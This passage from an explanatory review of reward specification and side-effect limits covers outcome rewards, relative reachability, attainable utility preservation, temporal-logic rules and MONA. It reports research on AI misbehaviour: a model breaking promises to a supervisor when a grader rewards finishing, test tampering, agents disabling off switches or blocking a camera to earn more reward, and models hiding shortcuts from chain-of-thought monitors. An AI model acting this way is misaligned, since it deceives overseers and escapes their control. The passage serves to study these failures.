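A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The second party is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it and adopt the style for their sake.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. It reports average results for three style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest stages, whether the grader was compared with the leadership, users or a fictional EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little.

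Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, as a percentage of about 300 attempts in each case.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
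|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time, so testing its honesty under that belief would have been misleading. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model before and after Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained it in a way that led it to tamper with its tests. Its average gap on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

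The trend comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and was weaker on two of the four main sets of tasks. The extra documents may have changed more than the intended belief. In the early model, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The method took a lot of adjustment to work, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, but they had no comparable run with feedback on individual steps to test this.

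## Why an outcome does not determine the means

Even if a success detector never made a mistake and rewarded a robot exactly when the cup stood on the shelf, the reward would contain no information about how the cup got there.

For example, a robot has to carry a cup to a shelf across the room, and a vase stands on the direct path. The direct route takes 6 steps and knocks the vase over, while the detour takes 8 and avoids it. Both earn a reward of 1 on arrival, when the episode ends. With a discount γ of 0.95, the direct route is worth 0.95⁶, or about 0.735, and the detour 0.95⁸, or about 0.663. Training therefore favours the route that breaks the vase.

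The direct route scores higher because the discount favours speed, not because the reward favours breaking the vase. Any discount below 1 ranks the routes the same way. The detour would score higher only if hitting the vase made the robot fail often enough. At γ = 0.95, this requires the direct route to succeed less than about 90% of the time, since 0.735 × 0.90 is about 0.663. An outcome reward thus discourages damage only when it gets in the way of the task.

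### What settles a tie

Without a discount, both routes have a return of 1, and which one the robot learns depends on the initial policy and on chance. Suppose the untrained policy reaches the shelf by the direct route in 3% of attempts and by the detour in 1%. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the reweighting rule from the section on exploiting detectors multiplies the probabilities of both routes by the same factor. However high the success rate rises, the robot still takes the direct route and breaks the vase in three of every four successes.

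Without the penalty, the imbalance can grow. In a simple model, the policy has one adjustable number for each of the three outcomes, and gradient ascent changes the number for outcome i in proportion to

πᵢ(rᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the outcome's current share, rᵢ is its reward and J is the success rate. The direct route starts with three times the detour's share, so its number rises three times as fast. By the time failures have fallen to 1% of attempts, the direct route accounts for about 98% and the detour for about 1%.

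Real training works from samples, so chance also affects which route the agent learns. If the first few successes happen to be detours, the agent may learn to take the detour instead. Two runs with the same reward and the same final success rate could therefore produce agents that treat the vase differently.

### Pushing what the demonstrations grasped

This freedom is also the main advantage of outcome specifications over demonstrations. In one simulated task in *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), a robot had to put a can next to a pot. All the demonstrations showed it grasping, lifting and placing the can. After training with the simulator's success check as the only reward, the policy pushed the can across the table instead, and its success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. It also learned to push in a task where it had to place one object to the right of another, and success rose from 28.7% to 37.5%.

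The paper calls this behaviour a "pushcut" and explains that pushing and grasping earn the same reward if they succeed. The developers had also removed the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, partly because it might limit exploration. Training may have favoured pushing because it failed less often. It could also have favoured speed, even without a discount, because the training formula divides each attempt's update by its number of actions. Each action in a short success therefore gets a larger update than each action in a long one.

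*VLA-RL* (2025) reports that episodes became shorter as its robot policies improved, and interprets this as more efficient movement. But if episodes end on success and failed ones run until the time limit, a higher success rate lowers the average length even if successful attempts take as long as before.

A reward for an outcome leaves the means open, but the policy has to succeed sometimes before the reward can strengthen any behavior. On five tasks, a policy that had seen no demonstrations succeeded 0% of the time both before and after training. With 100 demonstrations per task, training raised the average success rate from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it raised the rate from 28.2% to 50.4%.

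Whether a discovered method like pushing is acceptable depends on what the success check leaves out. Pushing a sealed can across a bare table is probably fine. Pushing an open can of paint might spill it, and pushing a hot pan might scorch the table, yet both would pass a check of the object's final position. The demonstrations don't resolve this, because they don't show whether the person grasped the can for a reason or out of habit. Similarly, a language model rewarded only for its final answer can earn full reward for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

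### Protecting the vase with a picture

A goal image of the tidy room can include the vase, but this may not solve the problem. The next table shows how many of three features (the cup, the vase and the arm's resting position) differ from the image at the end of an attempt. The cup is on the shelf in every row.

| Result | All three features | Cup only | Cup and vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, arm as in the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
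| Vase intact, arm elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase broken, arm as in the picture | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase intact, arm as in the picture, but the arm narrowly missed someone's face on the way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing everything in the picture protects the vase, but it treats a broken vase and a misplaced arm as equally bad. It also penalises harmless changes that other people make. If someone has put flowers in the vase since the user took the picture, the robot gets a better score by removing them.

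Comparing only the cup removes these demands, but it also removes the protection. Nasiriany and colleagues point out that ignoring a feature amounts to using a goal distribution that gives all its values equal probability, so a broken vase is as acceptable as an intact one. The last column gives the right answer about the vase, but the user has to anticipate the vase and everything else the robot might break. None of the three protects a vase outside the picture.

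The near miss scores 0 in every column because it leaves no trace. The order of events can also be missing from the final scene. A robot that carries an open jar across the kitchen and then closes it produces the same final scene as one that closes the jar first. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) gives the example of a clean bowl that touches something contaminated with raw food. The bowl may look the same afterwards, but whether it is safe to use depends on what it touched and whether anyone has washed it since.

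### What a reward on states can express

A reward can depend on more than the final state. A *Markov reward* depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but on nothing earlier. It can penalise the step at which a vase falls or a robot arm comes too close to a face. This makes it much more flexible than an outcome check, but Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express.

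A small example shows why. A robot passes two junctions and can go left or right at each. The user accepts left-left and right-right, because changing sides would cut across the path of people walking by. At the second junction, the state doesn't record which way the robot went at the first. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for going left and right at the first junction, and b_L and b_R the discounted rewards at the second. If both acceptable routes are to beat both unacceptable ones, then

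(a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R) > (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L).

Both sides are sums of the same four numbers, so the inequality can't hold. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

Not all of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples matter in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. But when Abel and colleagues picked sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, they found that in nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed as a reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, although it needs a complete description of the environment.

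Nasiriany and colleagues conclude that goal distributions can represent any reward on states "and therefore any task". They are right about rewards, but the theorem limits the claim about tasks. In the example with two junctions, no reward on states is suitable unless the state includes the robot's earlier choice.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that whether a Markov reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. A Markov reward can make any single policy the best one if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. One way is to give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other. But this requires someone to know the right action in every state, which outcome specification was meant to avoid.

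Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate ask whether a reward can rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. For example, a user might want the highest success rate among policies that break a vase in at most 1% of attempts.

| Policy | Success (%) | Vase broken (%) | User's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 80.1 | 1 | 1 |
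| C | 99.0 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the reward is 1 for success minus w for a broken vase, with no discount. B beats A only if 0.001 is more than 0.01w, so w must be below 0.1. A beats C only if 0.80 is more than 0.99 − 0.02w, so w must be above 9.5. No weight satisfies both. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward ranked all policies correctly in such a problem, some weighted sum would too, so no Markov reward can do so here. A rough penalty can still be useful. With w = 10, A correctly ranks above C, but B wrongly comes last.

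Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what must remain possible, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Breaking a vase violates this instruction because no later action can restore the vase. In a known environment, someone could list every state from which the start state can't be reached and penalise those states. The list would be wrong in another environment, and they prove that no single Markov reward expresses such an instruction in every environment.

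### Adding memory to the state

The two-junction problem disappears if the state also records which side the robot took first. The reward can then be 1 for staying on that side. In principle the state could contain the entire history, but the number of histories grows too quickly. With only 10 distinguishable situations per step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, so the agent would almost never see the same history twice. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards based on history partly for this reason.

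A *reward machine* keeps a much smaller record. It is a list of memory states with rules for moving between them, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) says it keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. The jar needs only two memory states. The machine starts in "no violation" and moves permanently to "violation" if the robot lifts the jar while it is open. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains that the reward is Markov in the pair (s,u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's state. Ordinary learning algorithms can then work with this pair.

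Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, add a memory of physical damage. Every object in their simulator has a health value h, which starts at 100 and changes according to

h(t) = h(t − 1) − total damage at step t.

Damage from a knock or a squeeze is Λ × max(load − threshold, 0), where Λ is larger for fragile objects. If a vase has a threshold of 20 and a Λ of 2, a load of 30 lowers its health by 20, to 80. Its health stays at 80 even if the vase looks unharmed, so a check at the end of the episode can detect the knock.

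Even with memory, someone has to decide which events or quantities matter enough to record, and the reward has to depend on them. More elaborate languages for describing tasks also involve trade-offs. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective. Reward machines can express tasks that some of the others cannot, and vice versa. The most expressive formalisms are probably too hard to optimise in general.

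### Damage in completed tasks

Simulators with this kind of memory can measure how often a successful attempt breaks a safety rule. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies on 200 household tasks, such as taking a dish from a crowded table without toppling anything. It fine-tuned four pretrained policies on demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a safety rule, but 6% to 21% of their successful attempts, depending on the policy, still broke one. Two of the policies had almost the same success rate (32.0% and 31.8%), but one broke a rule in 23.8% of all its attempts and the other in 17.5%.

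A low violation rate can also be misleading. Before the extra training, the policies seemed safe in 78% to 83% of attempts, but often only because the arm never touched anything relevant. When it did touch something relevant, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time.

Huang and colleagues monitored seven policies across two sets of simulated tasks and counted violations per opportunity (for example, per grasp or release of an object). Failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times the violation rate of successful ones, which fits the idea that much unsafe behaviour also interferes with the task. In plating and serving food, however, the rate was about 0.10 in successful attempts and 0.06 overall, so the unsafe contact may have been part of how the robot succeeded. Policies that succeeded more often were also safer on the simpler set of tasks. On the more complex set they tended to be less safe, but with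 only five policies this could be chance.

Peng and colleagues' policies learned by imitation, so their figures show how much harm a success check misses. The drawer experiments in *CriticHack* come closer to measuring how much harm an outcome reward causes. Even when the reward was the simulator's exact signal, the arm pulled out the upper drawer slightly more often after training, mostly in attempts that opened both drawers and counted as successes. Some of this increase may reflect the larger number of successes. *OopsieVerse* would allow a more direct test, because each of its 32 tasks has both a damaging shortcut and a harmless alternative.

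For software agents, the damage may be that they exceed their permissions. Højmark and colleagues measured an example, a model breaking its promises, but the model could not finish its task without the forbidden tool. The result therefore doesn't show how often it would break the promise if a permitted route existed but was slower.

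## Adding limits on the means

A user who wants the vase left alone could write that into the reward, but would then also have to think of the open paint, the hot pan and everything else in the house. Researchers have therefore looked for limits that require less foresight. Some methods discourage large changes of any kind, and others infer what the owners care about from the state of the room. When the user can name the danger, a program can check every moment of an attempt against a written rule, or an overseer can judge each step.

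### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

r(s,a) − β d(s′; b).

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a *baseline* state, d measures how much s′ differs from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Their measure asks which states the agent can still get to. Let R(x;y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. Without a discount and with predictable actions, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all |S| states:

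d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b;x) − R(s;x), 0).

Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. That makes 40 states, all of which the robot can reach at first. Walking around rules out none of them, so it carries no penalty. Breaking one vase rules out the 20 states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both leaves 10 states and a penalty of 0.75.

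A simpler penalty of 1 applies whenever the agent can no longer return to the baseline. The penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so a robot that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues compared this penalty with relative reachability in a *gridworld*, a tiny simulated world made of squares, where a box blocked the agent's way. With the simpler penalty, the agent took the shortest path and got the box permanently stuck in a corner. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer path and pushed the box to the side.

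The weight β has to suit the task. In the previous section, breaking the vase raised the return by about 0.07. If the vase breaks at step 3 and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.5β once, the discounted penalty is about 0.43β, so any β above 0.17 makes the detour better. At β = 0.5, the discounted penalty is about 0.2. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette might incur the same penalty and still get a higher return by breaking them, because the reward for the omelette is much larger.

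### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues compare three.

| Baseline | The state it compares with | Bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its last action | None |

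In one test, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carried a dish to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counted as a deviation. With discounted reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back because it penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, and later actions can't cancel that penalty.

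The stepwise version needs a correction for delayed harm, because a vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact one step later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, with and without the action, in which the agent does nothing further. Doing nothing can be a poor standard of comparison. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so a driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

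### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of reachable states with a set of extra reward functions R₁, R₂, …, which have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the most the agent could earn under Rᵢ after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) gives the agent the reward

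R(s,a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅).

Suppose there are two extra rewards, worth 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing. If walking into the vase changes them to 1 and 6, the total change is 3 out of 10. With λ at 0.67, the value in the main experiments, the agent loses 0.2.

The extra rewards were random numbers attached to states, and none of them described a crate or a vase. In one test, five of these rewards were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between goals, since an action that traps the agent or breaks something tends to affect many goals at once, probably including the one the designer left out.

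AUP penalises gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. In one gridworld, the episode ended early unless the agent disabled its off switch. Disabling the switch increased what the agent could achieve, so a penalty for losses alone would not have discouraged it. The next table shows which agents behaved as intended.

| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
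| Don't push a crate into a corner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Don't bump into a person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Don't disable the off switch | No | No | Yes |
| Don't put a rescued vase back on the belt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Don't stop a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about the measures themselves. Both penalised agents also planned with a perfect model of their world. A version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the off switch.

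Neither method scales easily. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, and AUP requires a value function for every extra reward. AUP also offers no principled way to choose the weight λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) addresses this by raising the weight after each harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones.

The more basic objection is that a general penalty can't distinguish changes the user wants from changes the user doesn't want. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains makes this worse. At λ above 1, Turner and colleagues' agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent could then no longer earn any of the extra rewards.

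### Reading preferences from the room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers what people want from the state in which the robot starts. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people care about it, because otherwise it would probably be broken by now.

Suppose each careless crossing of the room breaks the vase with probability 0.1. After 20 crossings, a careless owner's vase would be intact with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A careful owner's vase would almost certainly be intact. An intact vase is therefore about eight times as likely if the owner is careful.

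The algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, does this for many features at once. It describes a state by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that the resident, Alice, has a reward θᵀf(s) with unknown weights θ. It then works as follows:

1. It assumes that Alice has acted for T steps and usually chose actions that were good under her reward, but chose almost at random when little depended on the choice.
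2. For a trial set of weights, it computes the probability that her behaviour would lead to the state s₀ that the robot now sees. This means adding up all the pasts τ that end there: p(s₀|θ) = Σ p(τ|θ).
3. It adjusts the weights to make s₀ more probable, with a preference for weights near zero.
4. It adds the inferred reward to the one the user specified, and the robot plans with the sum.

Shah and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds against an agent that followed only the stated task and one that used relative reachability.

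| Test | Stated task only | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fragile toy train that moves | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery the task doesn't mention | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

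A fourth agent, which lost reward for any difference from the starting features, immediately broke the toy train so that it would stay where it was.

The battery test illustrates the objection to side-effect penalties. The agent with relative reachability treated moving a battery into the train as damage and let the train stop. The agent using the inference method inferred from the one missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, so it delivered the next battery. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because that explanation fitted the state of the room nearly as well.

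In the last test, Alice's route never passed the vase, so the vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, and the robot walked into it. The result improved when the algorithm did not know where Alice had started and had to consider every possible starting point, because some of the routes from those points passed the vase.

This assumes that the robot already knows the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to Alice's actions and how it changes by itself. Without that knowledge, it couldn't tell whether the vase survived because she avoided it or because it was made of steel. The experimenters also chose the features by hand, and a robot with no feature for broken vases could not learn to protect them. When T, the length of time Alice had been acting, was set too high, the algorithm still learned what to avoid but underestimated her interest in the apples, since two apples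 were few for such a long period.

The method also tends to favour leaving things as they are, which can conflict with the task, and it can give the robot jobs nobody asked for. Shah and colleagues doubt whether a robot should start harvesting apples because it has seen a basket of them, when the user may have wanted something else.

### Rules over the whole attempt

A user who knows what must not happen can state it directly as a rule. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for conditions on a sequence of states, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The robotics survey by Wan and colleagues describes a version called signal temporal logic, which gives each attempt a *satisfaction margin*, a number that is positive if the attempt obeyed the rule and negative if it didn't.

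If the arm must always stay more than 20 cm from any face, the margin is the smallest value of (distance − 20) over the attempt. For distances of 60, 35, 22 and 40 cm, the margin is 2 cm. If the arm's closest distance is 15 cm, the margin is −5 cm, even if the final scene is perfect. A rule with "eventually" uses the largest value instead of the smallest, and joining two rules with "and" uses the lower of their margins, so a task can be "eventually the cup is on the shelf, and always the arm is clear of faces". Someone still has to decide how a centimetre of cup position compares with a centimetre of distance from a face, because the lower margin determines the score.

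The calculation is the same for a recorded attempt, a simulated one or a prediction. Wan and colleagues give an example of each. SafeManip, the benchmark with the contaminated bowl, checks recorded attempts, TGPO scores simulated ones, and ConformalSTL checks a model's predictions of what the robot will do next. Predictions can be wrong, so ConformalSTL adds a safety allowance, which is a high percentile of the predictor's errors on cases with known outcomes. If 95% of those errors were below 3 cm, a predicted margin of 5 cm is reassuring, but a margin of 2 cm is not.

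A rule can also act as a constraint during training. *Constrained optimisation* maximises the expected return E[G] while keeping the expected amount of harm E[C] at or below a limit d. A common method gives harm a penalty weight, raising the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The user in the previous section wanted the most successful policy among those that break a vase in at most 1% of attempts, an ordering that no Markov reward could express. A constraint can express this exactly, but the solution may use a policy that the user had ruled out. A robot that tosses a coin between policy A (80% success, no broken vases) and policy C (99% success, a broken vase in 2% of attempts) succeeds 89.5% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the user's favourite, B. It breaks the vase in 1% of attempts, so it meets the limit, but only because the limit applies to the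 average of A and C.

A *safety filter* works on single actions while the robot is running. It lets the policy's choice through if the result is safe and otherwise substitutes another action. In one common form, a function h(s) measures the distance to the limit, and the filter accepts an action only if

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s).

If the arm is 50 cm from a face and the limit is 20 cm, h is 30. With α = 0.2, h must still be at least 24 after the next step, so the arm may move at most 6 cm closer. If it moves the full 6 cm, it may move at most 4.8 cm closer on the following step, so it slows down as it nears the limit. Other filters check whether any position the robot could reach during a planned movement overlaps an obstacle. Wan and colleagues also cover methods that supply a formal proof for every possible trajectory.

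Such a proof depends on its assumptions, which for the filter in the example are that the person stays still and that the robot knows where the person's face is. More generally, a program can check a rule only if something measures every quantity in the rule whenever it matters.

| Rule | What the robot must measure |
|---|---|
| Keep the arm 20 cm from any face | Positions of the arm and of everyone nearby, throughout the attempt |
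| Close the jar before lifting it | Whether the lid is on and when the jar leaves the table |
| Don't serve from a contaminated bowl | Everything the bowl has touched, and whether anyone has washed it since |
| Don't squeeze the glass too hard | The force of the grip |

A simulator can supply all of these measurements, but a camera can't measure force and may lose sight of the lid behind the gripper. Rules over trajectories therefore face the same difficulty as the hand-written rewards in the first section, and they also require measurements without interruption.

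Someone also has to think of each constraint. Turner and colleagues reject constraints as a general answer because they assume the designer can't list every relevant one. Some systems now ask a language model to write the checking code, which saves effort, but Wan and colleagues note that some of these checks test only whether the code runs. Krakovna and colleagues add that strict constraints can forbid too much. An agent that must always be able to restore the starting state can never make an omelette, whatever the reward, because it can't undo breaking the eggs.

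### Judging each step

An overseer can judge a robot's actions without writing a rule for them in advance. Uesato and colleagues' step labels were an early version of this for language models. But an agent trained on the sum of its step rewards can still accept a bad rating now in exchange for a larger reward later.

*MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that exchange. Ordinary training gives each action credit for everything that follows, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …. Under MONA, an action's credit is its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who rates how promising the action looks. Because later rewards don't count, the agent has no incentive to look ahead, and the overseer does so instead.

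In one of the gridworlds used to test MONA, an agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. The user wants only one box moved, so a camera watches the hole and the episode ends after the first box. An agent with ordinary training learns to block the camera with a box and then move more boxes than the user wants. If blocking the camera earns nothing immediately but raises the later reward from 1 to 2, ordinary training credits the blocking move with nearly 2, while MONA credits it only with the overseer's approval, which is low if the overseer sees no good reason for the move. In the experiments, the MONA agent moved one box and did not block the camera.

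In another experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary training encouraged tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for the tests depended only on a judge's opinion of them, so the model gained nothing by making the later step easier.

MONA limits the agent's freedom to find its own means, which made outcome specification attractive. Under MONA, the robot that learned to push a can instead of lifting it would have done so only if the overseer could see beforehand that pushing was a good idea. If the overseer waits to see the outcome and then approves whatever worked, the incentive that MONA was meant to remove returns. MONA also doesn't help if the agent can deceive the overseer in a single step.

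### Penalising what a model writes

An overseer of a language model may be tempted to judge its written reasoning as well as its actions, because the reasoning often shows plainly that the model is about to take a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the model's reasoning.

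A simple example shows the effect. Suppose passing the check earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning is 0.5. An honest attempt then earns 0.6 on average, which is more than the 0.5 for a shortcut the model mentions but less than the 1 for a shortcut it doesn't mention.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and anyone who relied on its reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed these. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned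 ones roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run and not part of any production model, but Google also looked at a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. Mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI had found something similar in a deliberate test. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a weaker model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of a stronger one and detected its shortcuts far better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's judgment to the reward improved the agents at first. With more training, they still took shortcuts, but their reasoning no longer showed them.

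A model's reasoning may stop being informative even if the penalty for shortcuts doesn't apply to it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models with the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The initial model presumably wrote that way too, so the penalty for moving away from it would have favoured similar-sounding reasoning, whatever the model then did.
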